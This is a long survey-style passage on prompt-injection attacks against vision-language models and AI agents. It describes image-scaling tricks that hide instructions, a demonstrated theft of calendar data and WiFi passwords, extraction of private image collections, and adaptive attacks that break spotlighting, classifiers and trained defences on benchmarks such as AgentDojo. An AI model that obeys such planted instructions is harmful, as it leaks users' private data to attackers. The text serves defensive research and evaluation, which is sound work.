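In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which describes pictures that look harmless at full size and show an instruction only after the product has shrunk them for the model. One such picture made an assistant email the user's calendar data to an attacker. Turning up the contrast of the uploaded picture would have revealed the off-white text that Riley Goodside showed GPT-4V in 2023, but it doesn't reveal these instructions.

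### How shrinking can reveal text

Large images take more computing to process, so many products send the model only a smaller copy. The user still sees the original.

To make the copy, software turns many pixels into a few. A computer stores each pixel of a grey picture as a number, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Suppose a row of 12 pixels shrinks to three, so each group of four becomes one. The table shows an invented row and three ways to shrink it.

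| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size row | 200, 200, 40, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 40, 200 |
| Keep only the third pixel of each group | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| Average, with the two middle pixels counting three times as much as the outer two | 140 | 200 | 140 |
| Plain average | 160 | 200 | 160 |

At full size, the row of pixels is light grey with two dark specks, which few people would notice in a photograph of gravel or cloth. If the software shrinks the picture by keeping only the third pixel of each group, two of the three remaining pixels are dark, and many such rows can form letters. Shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width and height this way keeps one pixel in 16, so an attacker can leave the other 15 unchanged.

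Averaging gives the attacker less contrast, but the attack can still succeed if some pixels count more than others. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, computes each new pixel from 16 old ones with unequal weights. Software libraries also implement the same method slightly differently, so Trail of Bits had to work out how each product shrank pictures before it could make an attack image that worked on it. It did this with test images such as checkerboards and slanted edges, which each method distorts differently.

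The trick was already known in 2019, when Xiao and colleagues made a picture of sheep that turned into a wolf when software shrank it. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) reproduces the example. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues analysed why such attacks work and how to prevent them. They stressed that the attack doesn't depend on the model, because the tampering takes effect before the model receives the picture. At the time, the likely target was a system that sorted pictures into categories, and the harm was a wrong label. Trail of Bits instead hid a sentence in the picture and aimed it at a model that could use tools.

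### The calendar theft

The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant for programmers. Trail of Bits connected it to the automation service Zapier through the Model Context Protocol so that the assistant could use the user's other accounts.

1. The user gives the assistant an ordinary-looking picture. The command line shows no preview.
2. Software shrinks the picture, and the instructions appear in the small copy.
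3. The model follows them and uses Zapier's tools to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

The Zapier connection's default settings approved every tool call in advance, so the assistant never asked the user for permission. If it had asked, the user could have noticed an email they hadn't requested. Besides the instruction in the picture, the theft required a tool that could read private data, a tool that could send it out, and a setting that let both run without approval.

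Trail of Bits also got the scaling attack to work on Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's workbench for developers) and Genspark, an AI product from another company. It described the theft in detail only for Gemini CLI and gave no success rates. It expected many other products to be vulnerable.

### Showing people what the model sees

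The attack depends on the model receiving a different picture from the one the user sees. Vertex AI Studio made this worse by displaying the large version while the model worked from the small one. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that a victim using a command line may never see the small version.

Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a product has to shrink an image, it should show the user the version the model will receive, including in command-line tools and APIs. The user could then see text that was invisible at full size before the model acts on it.

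A preview helps only if someone looks at it. When an agent opens pictures in emails or on web pages by itself, no one is there to see a preview, and people who approve tool calls without reading them will probably ignore previews too. Trail of Bits therefore considers the strongest defence to be a rule that text inside a picture can never start a sensitive tool call unless the user explicitly confirms it.

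A product could also switch to a safer way of shrinking images. *Preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning*, the research institute BIFOLD's account of the 2020 study, reports that a few methods withstand the attack and that software can restore a tampered picture. Quiring and colleagues claimed that their defence stopped every variant, even when the attacker knew about it. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) found that software could reliably detect attacks that changed the whole shrunken picture. Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of method, since attacks also work on methods other than the three most common.

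Newer work supports that advice. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues used an image generator to build words into textures such as foliage and woven fabric, so that the words became readable when the picture was shrunk. These attacks do not depend on which pixels the software keeps. When the researchers tried plain averaging as a defence, 67% of the attacks still worked, compared with 68% without it. Blurring and JPEG compression did no better.

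Their main test used 300 pictures and four commercial models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model what text it could see. They counted an attack as successful if the model missed the planted words at 512 by 512 pixels but reported them after the picture was shrunk.

| Size of the small picture | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 by 64 pixels | 58.75% |
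| 128 by 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 by 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 by 336 | 5.60% |

The researchers chose 64 pixels as a stress test, and the attack nearly disappears at larger sizes. Agents also read the hidden instructions far more often than they obeyed them. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages that an agent had to use, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a harmful action in only 4%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. With the comparison pictures, both agents took harmful actions about 2% of the time.

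Image-scaling attacks succeed more often when the attacker can revise the image after each response from the target model. *Chameleon* (2025) describes a program that does this. It succeeded 84.5% of the time, while fixed images averaged 32.1%.

Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, ScaleGuard, which automates the comparison that a preview leaves to the user. It asks a model to read the picture at full size and in nine smaller versions, and rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. ScaleGuard cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attack pictures and rejected none of 70 harmless ones. The researchers then adapted the attack to the detector once, and ScaleGuard cut its success rate from 42.5% to 15% on 40 new pictures. The model has to read every picture ten times, and the researchers did not measure the delay this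 adds.

### Text hidden in photographs

An attacker can also hide text that is already present in the full-size image, as Goodside did, but the model may also fail to detect text that is too faint for a person to notice.

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off with everyday photographs and GPT-4-turbo, already an old model by 2026. The planted text told the model to print a meaningless string instead of describing the photograph. When the letters were bright purple, the 12 wordings they tried worked between 73% and 100% of the time. Shrinking the letters soon made the attack fail.

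The researchers then used software to find plain areas of the photograph, such as pavement or sky, and coloured the text to match. Their most thorough way of blending the letters into the background worked at most 10% of the time, because the model often missed them too. Using a single colour close to the area's average worked 41% of the time, and changing the wording raised this to 64%.

The 64% is probably too high for a real assistant. Nagaraja and colleagues sent the photograph with no accompanying text, so the planted sentence was the only instruction the model received. They also didn't report testing whether people noticed the planted sentence.

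Ding and colleagues combined faint lettering with computed changes to the rest of the image. They computed the changes on three openly available image encoders, hoping they would also work on the closed models. The changes moved the image's vectors closer to those of an image that plainly displays the attacker's sentence. No colour value, including those in the lettering, could change by more than 16 on the 255-point scale.

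Two tests used 100 pictures each. In one, the user asked for a description of the picture and the attacker wanted a particular sentence, such as a suggestion to search for something. In the other, the user asked a science question and the attacker wanted the answer "None of the above".

| Model | Attacker's sentence in place of a description | Attacker's answer to a science question |
|---|---|---|
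| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

These rates are much higher than anyone achieved in 2023 and 2024 with images computed on open models to carry an instruction to closed ones. But Ding and colleagues counted an answer as a success if another model rated its similarity to the target above 0.3 on a scale up to 1. For the science questions, the average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.82, almost the same as the success rate, so nearly all the successes must have been close to the target answer. For the descriptions, the average was 0.339, so a typical success only partly resembled the attacker's sentence. An attacker who wants the model to write out a web address or an email address needs every character to be correct.

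Without the faint lettering, the success rate on GPT-4o's descriptions fell from 74% to 54%. The lettering alone had little effect unless the user asked whether the picture contained text. Success rates were low on Claude 4.5, so the attack does not carry over to every closed model, although the experiment doesn't explain why.

### From a misled model to stolen data

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test bed of more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and used a program to search for attacks on AI agents working in them. Their judging software checks what happened in the simulated service, for instance whether a payment went through, so an attack does not count if the agent only talks about obeying.

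In one of their examples, the agent works on a simulated Windows computer and can run commands. An attacker sends it a picture containing hidden text, which the agent reads while processing the picture. The agent then runs a command that sends the computer's saved WiFi passwords to an address the attacker controls. It met all of Willison's conditions for theft because it had access to the passwords, read a stranger's picture, and could reach the internet through its command line.

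Chen and colleagues listed this case among five with especially severe consequences, so it shows that a picture can cause a complete theft, but not how often that would happen. They also found that agents were particularly vulnerable when attackers combined several methods, including text in pictures.

#### Copying a private picture collection

In a different attack, the attacker is the person asking the questions. Some assistants compare the vector of a user's picture with the vectors of pictures in a private collection, much as others search documents, and pass the closest matches to the model with the question. Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) studied systems that answer with a picture in *Walking the Embedding Space*. One example is a medical assistant that shows a doctor a comparable scan. The owner wants people to use the collection but not copy it.

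Jica and colleagues assumed that a filter would catch any malicious instruction sent as text, so their program sent a harmless text request and hid the real instruction in the query picture. The hidden instruction told the model to reproduce the picture it had retrieved. Each new query blended one of the attacker's pictures with one already recovered. The blend had a different vector from either, so the search returned pictures that earlier queries had missed. For blending, the program favoured recovered pictures that had led to new finds.

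With 2,500 queries, the attack recovered up to 611 different radiology images, 566 document scans or 416 general pictures, depending on the collection. That was up to 5.6 times as many as a version that did not learn from earlier answers. The attacker needed to know only what kind of service they were targeting, which providers usually advertise. Putting the instruction in the picture worked almost as well as typing it.

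The experiments covered only systems that return pictures, which Jica and colleagues call an emerging kind of product. They suggest that an attacker could also plant such a picture for somebody else to submit. The copied scan would then appear on that person's screen, so the attacker would still need a way to retrieve it, which the experiments did not test. Limiting queries per account would slow the direct attack, which depends on thousands of them.

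### The same words as text and as a picture

The high success rates in some of these experiments make models seem especially easy to trick with images. To test this, researchers have to give a model the same words as text and as an image.

A model can read an instruction in an image without following it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers put instructions on a picture of a tiger and asked various models what the picture showed. Every model could report the words when asked about them, but only the larger ones, such as LLaVA-72B and GPT-4o, followed the instructions.

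Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, compared typed instructions with pictures of text. They wrote 21 pairs of harmless instructions that contradict each other, such as "write a sentence about a cat" and "write a sentence about a dog". They gave one instruction as text and the other as a picture, in both orders, and repeated each arrangement five times on six models. When a model received only one instruction, it followed it almost every time, in either form. When models received both, they followed the typed one more often, by a ratio that ranged from 2 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 300 (Kimi K2.6). Each model answered 420 questions, so a ratio of 300 means that Kimi followed the instruction in the picture about once.

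Zhang and colleagues think this happens because developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely with text, while pictures appear in training as things to describe or answer questions about. Two further experiments support this explanation. Instruction training raised the success rate of typed attacks on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, from 2.4% to 69%, but raised that of attacks in pictures only from 0% to 4.8%. When the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions shown as pictures, the success rate of attacks in pictures rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

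#### Speech

The same gap appears with sound. Zhang and colleagues used a speech program to record documents containing planted instructions, and gave the recordings to two models that accept audio. On GPT-Audio-Mini, 27.3% of the attacks worked when the documents were given as text, but only 1.3% when they were given as speech. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the figures were 50.5% and 15.8%. The models still understood the recordings well enough to answer most questions about them. The test was a small proof of concept. It used ordinary synthetic speech, so the results don't apply to the computed noise that Carlini and Wagner added to recordings in 2018.

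### Turning untrusted text into pictures

Zhang and colleagues used the gap to build a defence called Pictionary. Before the model reads an email, a web page or any other tool output, software converts it into a picture of black text on a white background. The user's request and the developer's instructions remain text. The model can still read the email, but it is less likely to obey a command shown in a picture.

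Earlier attempts to mark untrusted text used labels and delimiters, which an attacker can imitate. If the software instead converts every word of an email into pixels, an attacker who controls only those words can't disguise them as typed text.

The researchers tested ten models, first with seven fixed attacks. In a test with planted instructions in documents, the success rate fell from 75% to 0% on GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 64.3% on Grok 4.3. They also used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, travel and Slack tasks in which tool outputs contain planted instructions. Converting the text never increased the success rate in either test.

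The researchers then attacked their own defence. Two automated methods searched for better attacks, including ones designed for the picture form, and seven experts spent 144 hours doing the same for about $20,000. The researchers tried all the resulting attacks on six models and counted a case as broken if any attempt worked. The table gives results on AgentDojo, where the fixed attacks cover all the tasks and the collected attacks cover only the banking tasks.

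| Model | Fixed attacks, as text | Fixed attacks, as pictures | Collected attacks, as text | Collected attacks, as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

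Pictionary helped Claude Haiku 4.5 greatly but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite hardly at all. It also made little difference to the two strongest models, which already resisted most typed attacks. A company would have to test its own model before relying on this defence and again after every update, since training a model to work from screenshots may unintentionally remove the gap.

The conversion had mixed effects on the models' success at the user's own task in AgentDojo, from a loss of 14.4 percentage points to a gain of 9.7. In a test of real software repairs, GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%, while Kimi K2.6 stayed at 65%. Editing code requires the model to copy text exactly, and one misread character can ruin a correct repair. In customer-service tasks, where an approximate reading is enough, the loss was at most 2.1 points. Pictures also cost more to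 process than text, but the total cost never more than doubled.

Pictionary does not protect against the attacks in the rest of this section. If the untrusted material is already a picture, such as a screenshot or a scanned contract, there is no text to convert, and Zhang and colleagues state that they offer no protection in that case.

### A weaker way in that fewer people check

An attacker's plain written instruction probably works less well in a picture than as typed text. Kimura and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4V obeyed typed instructions more often than pictured ones, and Zhang and colleagues found the same gap in much newer models. However, earlier studies found that models refuse harmful requests less reliably when the request comes as a picture, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate weakness.

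Several of the highest success rates come from tests in which no typed instruction conflicted with the one in the picture. Nagaraja and colleagues typed nothing, and Jica and colleagues typed a harmless request that was compatible with the planted one. Zhao and colleagues tested web agents that had their own task, and these agents rarely acted on the hidden words. A picture with a planted instruction is therefore likely to be most dangerous when the user's request is vague, for example when someone tells an agent to do whatever an attached form requires.

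Images help attackers get past people and filters. Trail of Bits' attack worked because nobody saw the small copy of the image. Jica and colleagues based their attack on the assumption that services check typed text for malicious instructions but don't check pixels. They did not test that assumption on named products, so it may not hold everywhere.

Nagaraja and colleagues recommend extracting the text from every picture and checking it. They also suggest giving the model a cleaned-up written description instead of the picture. This could be risky, because a description that repeats the planted sentence would give it to the model as text, the form it obeys most readily according to the findings of Zhang and colleagues. It seems safer to use the extracted text only for the check, and to extract it from both the original and the shrunken copy that the model will receive.

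## October 2025: Filters and trained resistance are tested by attackers who adapt

Up to 2025, developers mostly tried to stop models from obeying planted instructions by marking untrusted text so that the model could recognise it, training the model to rank instructions by their source, or running a classifier to detect attacks. Published tests of these defences often reported that almost no attacks got through. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper, tested twelve defences against attackers who could keep revising their attacks, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

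### Marking untrusted text

Microsoft's marking method, spotlighting, changes the outside text itself before the model reads it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions:

- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document, and the system message tells the model never to obey anything between the two.
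- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a special character, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- Encoding converts the document into a standard code that a capable model can read without help.

The defences were tested on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing a variation of one simple attack that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. With no defence, the attack worked in more than half of the tests when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents. Adding a line to the system message telling the model not to take instructions from the document made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero.

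Datamarking did not harm the model's performance on ordinary tasks, but encoding did, because GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes misread the encoded text, though GPT-4 handled it well. Zhang and colleagues later had a similar problem when they turned untrusted text into images.

These results come from testing 2023 models against one simple attack that nobody had adapted to the defence. Hines and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who learned the system message could copy the delimiters, and they advised against using delimiters alone.

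### Training a model to rank instructions

OpenAI relies on training to make its models follow a ranking of messages in which text from a tool has the lowest priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explained how OpenAI could teach this ranking with two kinds of examples. In the first, the instructions were compatible. The researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels of the ranking. They trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at the top level. In the second, a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher one, and they trained the model to answer as if the lower one were absent. To produce realistic attacks on web searches, they trained another model to write planted instructions and rewarded it for confusing the original model.

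They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version trained without these examples. The largest improvement, 63%, was in resisting attempts to extract the system message. Robustness also rose by up to 34% against kinds of attack they had left out of the training, including instructions planted in the results of tools other than web browsing. General ability stayed about the same, but the model more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks.

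The researchers simplified the problem by treating every instruction found during browsing or tool use as one to ignore, although users sometimes want an assistant to follow such instructions. For this reason, AgentDyn, a newer test described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of instructions to five levels and treats violations of the top levels as more severe.

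### Classifiers and false alarms

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It checks the assistant's input or output, and the software blocks anything the classifier flags. A developer can add one without changing the main model.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the software blocks text that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate mail. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains an attack, and the classifier catches every attack but also flags 1% of harmless messages. It would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

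A filter can also raise that many false alarms and still miss the attacks. In the Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that flags improbable text. They set it to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text, which they considered a high rate, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Most of their attacks were written in ordinary sentences, which this kind of filter isn't designed to flag.

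### Measuring theft and useful work together

Researchers built benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases, to compare defences. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In each case, a tool returns a product review, note or email containing one of the attacker instructions. An attempt to steal data counts as successful only if the agent both fetches the private data and sends it to the attacker.

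In the theft cases, an agent based on GPT-4 fetched the data 32.7% of the time. After fetching the data, it sent it to the attacker 97.7% of the time, so 31.9% of the thefts succeeded. Across all the cases, including those that tried to move money or unlock a door, the success rate was 24%. Adding a stock phrase that told the model to disregard earlier instructions raised the rate to 47%. Attacks on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to use tools succeeded about 7% of the time, with or without the phrase.

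InjecAgent separately rates how relevant and clear the agent's replies are, but it does not check whether the agent finished the user's task. An agent that stopped working whenever it read anything suspicious could therefore get an excellent score and be useless. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, closed this gap with a set of simulated services, 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a user's task with an attacker's. AgentDojo reports three numbers:

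- the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it;
- the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted;
- the attack success rate, meaning the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Software checks the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account after each run. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because planted text that misled the agent might also mislead the judge. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also runs each attacker's task as if the user had requested it, to check that it is possible. If the task were impossible, the attack would fail whether or not the defence worked.

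These measures reveal a defence's drawbacks. When Debenedetti and colleagues added a classifier from the company Protect AI to an agent based on GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell to 8%, but false alarms greatly reduced the useful work the agent did. Repeating the user's request after each tool result increased useful work, presumably because it kept the model focused on the task.

Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions, such as the false memories that Rehberger planted in ChatGPT.

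### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a defence

AgentDojo came with a few ready-made attacks, and many developers tested their defences only on those. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned against this, because a defence against any given attack is easy to build. A developer can train a model on the known attacks, or similar ones, and reduce those attacks' success rate to near zero, but that is little evidence of how the model will handle new attacks.

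Their own results showed that small changes in wording matter. Their standard attack addressed the model and the user by name. Against GPT-4o, getting either name wrong cut the success rate from about 46% to about 23%. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised the success rate by a further 10%. A fixed list of attacks contains some wrong guesses like these, which a real attacker would correct.

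An adaptive attacker knows the defence and keeps adjusting the attack until it works or the budget runs out. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested such attacks on a small open model, Llama 3 8B, using 16 AgentDojo cases. A detector stopped the fixed attack in all 16, but attacks adjusted to the detector succeeded in five. When the defence was instructions in the prompt, the fixed attack succeeded in one case and the adaptive attack in seven. The sample is tiny, but adaptive attacks did better on InjecAgent, where each succeeded more than half the time. InjecAgent's prompts are much shorter, which probably made the attacks easier to optimise.

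### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) extended this test to twelve published defences. Ten protect against prompt injection, and the other two against users who try to get harmful answers. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations.

They assumed, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Their aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken, regardless of the price. All their attacks repeated the same cycle: propose a text, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and revise them. They used four kinds of attacker:

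- a program that uses the model's internal calculations to decide which words to change, which they tried on only one defence;
- a language model that proposes attacks and learns from its scores by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case;
- a search program in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target for each case;
- more than 500 people in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

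The table shows results for the seven defences added to ordinary models and tested on AgentDojo with the search program. The fixed attack is one of AgentDojo's own. The attack columns cover 80 cases, and the column for useful work covers the whole benchmark. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after untrusted text.

| Defence | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
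|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a test using only that attack would have made the model look immune. But the search program broke the undefended model in three quarters of cases. Spotlighting lowered that figure to 47%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro it made almost no difference: the program typically needed 14 queries to find a working attack with spotlighting and 13 without it.

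PIGuard was the classifier that best resisted attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only about half as many user tasks with it as without it. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers looked like ordinary office notes, much like Aim Labs' email to Copilot.

MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON treats them as coming from planted text. The defense relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

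The other five defences did no better. Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to resist planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which the search raised to 96%. Attacks on StruQ, another training method, succeeded in every case. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while it reads the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails. The learning attacker got past it every time and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy. The two defences against harmful requests, RPO and Circuit Breakers, failed 98% and 100% of the time.

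#### What people did better than programs

People and the search program attempted 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The best individual succeeded in 75%, but two others who tried all 29 did worse than the program. The comparison is rough because many people worked on each scenario, while the program had one run.

The contest also shows that a defence can look strong if researchers measure the share of attacks that work, and weak if they ask whether any attack works. Fewer than 1% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, but contestants still found a text that worked, and an attacker needs only one. Some models did worse with a defence than without one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions worked without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The contestants' skill and persistence varied between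 challenges, so this doesn't prove that spotlighting did harm.

#### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that an outsider might lack. For example, the search program received each classifier's confidence score, while many products show only whether a message got through. But if anyone can subscribe to an assistant, an attacker can test attacks on their own account and send the victim only the finished text.

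The researchers tested most of the defences one at a time, not as parts of finished products. They left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because their attacks would almost always have failed there, though such designs have drawbacks of their own. The results therefore apply to defences that depend on a model, whether the assistant or a classifier, recognising an attack. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as a lightweight way to stop careless attackers, but not as the only defence.

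### Is a lower rate enough?

Developers argue that an imperfect defence can still be worthwhile. Shi and colleagues wrote that nobody can guarantee how a large model will behave in the worst case, so most defences work by making an attack harder and more expensive. They tested this approach on Google's own models before the October study appeared, and several of them also worked on that study.

In their tests, a conversation contained a secret, such as a passport number, and the user asked Gemini to summarise an email or a meeting invitation. The attacker's text was in the email or invitation. The attacker had to find one text that worked for many users, which in simplified notation means finding the text *a* that maximises

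average over *u* and *s* of S( M(*u*, *s*, *a*), *s* )

Here *u* is the user's request, *s* is the secret and M is the model. S is 1 if the model calls a tool in a way that gives the secret to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The attacker never sees *u* or *s*, so the researchers' programs developed attack texts using invented conversations. Against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the programs found a highly successful text for less than $10.

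Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks paired with safe responses. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% for Gemini 2.0 to 18% for Gemini 2.5. The researchers next let three attack programs adapt to the new model.

| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
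|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training nearly eliminated one kind of attack and reduced the others, without a noticeable loss of general ability. But the best attack on the calendar still worked almost every time, and Shi and colleagues said they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only against the fixed set.

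The evidence that training forced attackers to use more queries is weaker. TAP needed half as many queries to find its best calendar text on Gemini 2.5 (2,160) as on Gemini 2.0 (4,320). For email, Actor Critic needed more queries on the newer model (1,560 instead of 540) and still succeeded less often. The counts are hard to compare because each is for finding a program's best text, and the best texts were not equally good.

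Adding a second defence, a warning against exposing private information, made a larger difference. The researchers placed it after the untrusted text, just before the model's reply, and TAP's success rate on the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. On Gemini 2.0, the warning alone had cut it to 10.8%. The warning worked much better than those Riley Goodside tried in 2022, but the tests involved only one extra tool call, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it would work less well in longer tasks. The warning could also stop users from sharing their own data on purpose.

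Developers also expect each generation of models to resist better. Wallace and colleagues were confident that much more training data would dramatically improve the resistance of OpenAI's models, though they expected their current ones to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. Shi and colleagues had tested successive versions of Google's Gemini since early 2024 and found that general ability improved dramatically while resistance did not. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. Google's experience suggests that developers have to work on resistance deliberately.

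OpenAI's view is that the problem may never be fully solved, so it does not promise immunity. The critics agree with that and draw a different conclusion. They say that a security boundary has to hold against someone who keeps trying, as Willison argued in 2022. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

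If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. In practice, an attacker who learns from each failure will do better, while a provider that notices repeated attempts can stop them early by closing the account. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence should not count as computationally secure if an attacker can break it with a day's use of ordinary hardware.

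A lower attack success rate helps most when an attacker has few chances or little to gain. A rare failure does little harm in a shop's assistant that can only look up opening hours. It is much harder to accept in an assistant that can read a company's contracts and send email, because an attacker can send one email to thousands of employees and may need only one success. Shi and colleagues also advised against relying on a model's own resistance alone and recommended safeguards around the model. They expected that without robust defences, developers would have to limit where they use agents.

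## 2025–2026: Why the theft is hard to notice

A company that cannot prevent every theft might still limit the damage by detecting one. The model, the filters around it, the user and the company's security staff could each detect a theft, but each has access to only part of what happens, and that part usually looks normal.

### A theft that looks like part of the job

Developers want a model to notice when a web page tells it to give away a secret. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested how much the attacker's wording affects whether the model notices.

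Rahman and Kim gave an agent a made-up secret, a web page to summarise and a tool for sending data. They instructed it not to show the secret to the user or send it anywhere except one trusted address. The attacker controlled only the web page. The sending tool only recorded what the agent tried to send, so no data left the researchers' computer. They ran each test with a clean page and with one containing the attack, and counted a theft only if the agent kept the secret in the clean run and leaked it in the other.

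Researchers began with ten kinds of openly worded attack. OpenAI's gpt-4o, released in 2024, leaked nothing in 200 attempts. They then rewrote one of these attacks in seven ways that never asked the agent to reveal anything. Some of the new pages presented the secret as a routine item the task required, and others made the attacker's address resemble the trusted one. Two of the seven worked on gpt-4o in all 20 attempts.

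The table gives the average leak rates for the six models in the study. The right-hand column also includes the original version of the rewritten attack, which slightly lowers some of the figures.

| Model | Openly worded attacks | Attacks presented as routine |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
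| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

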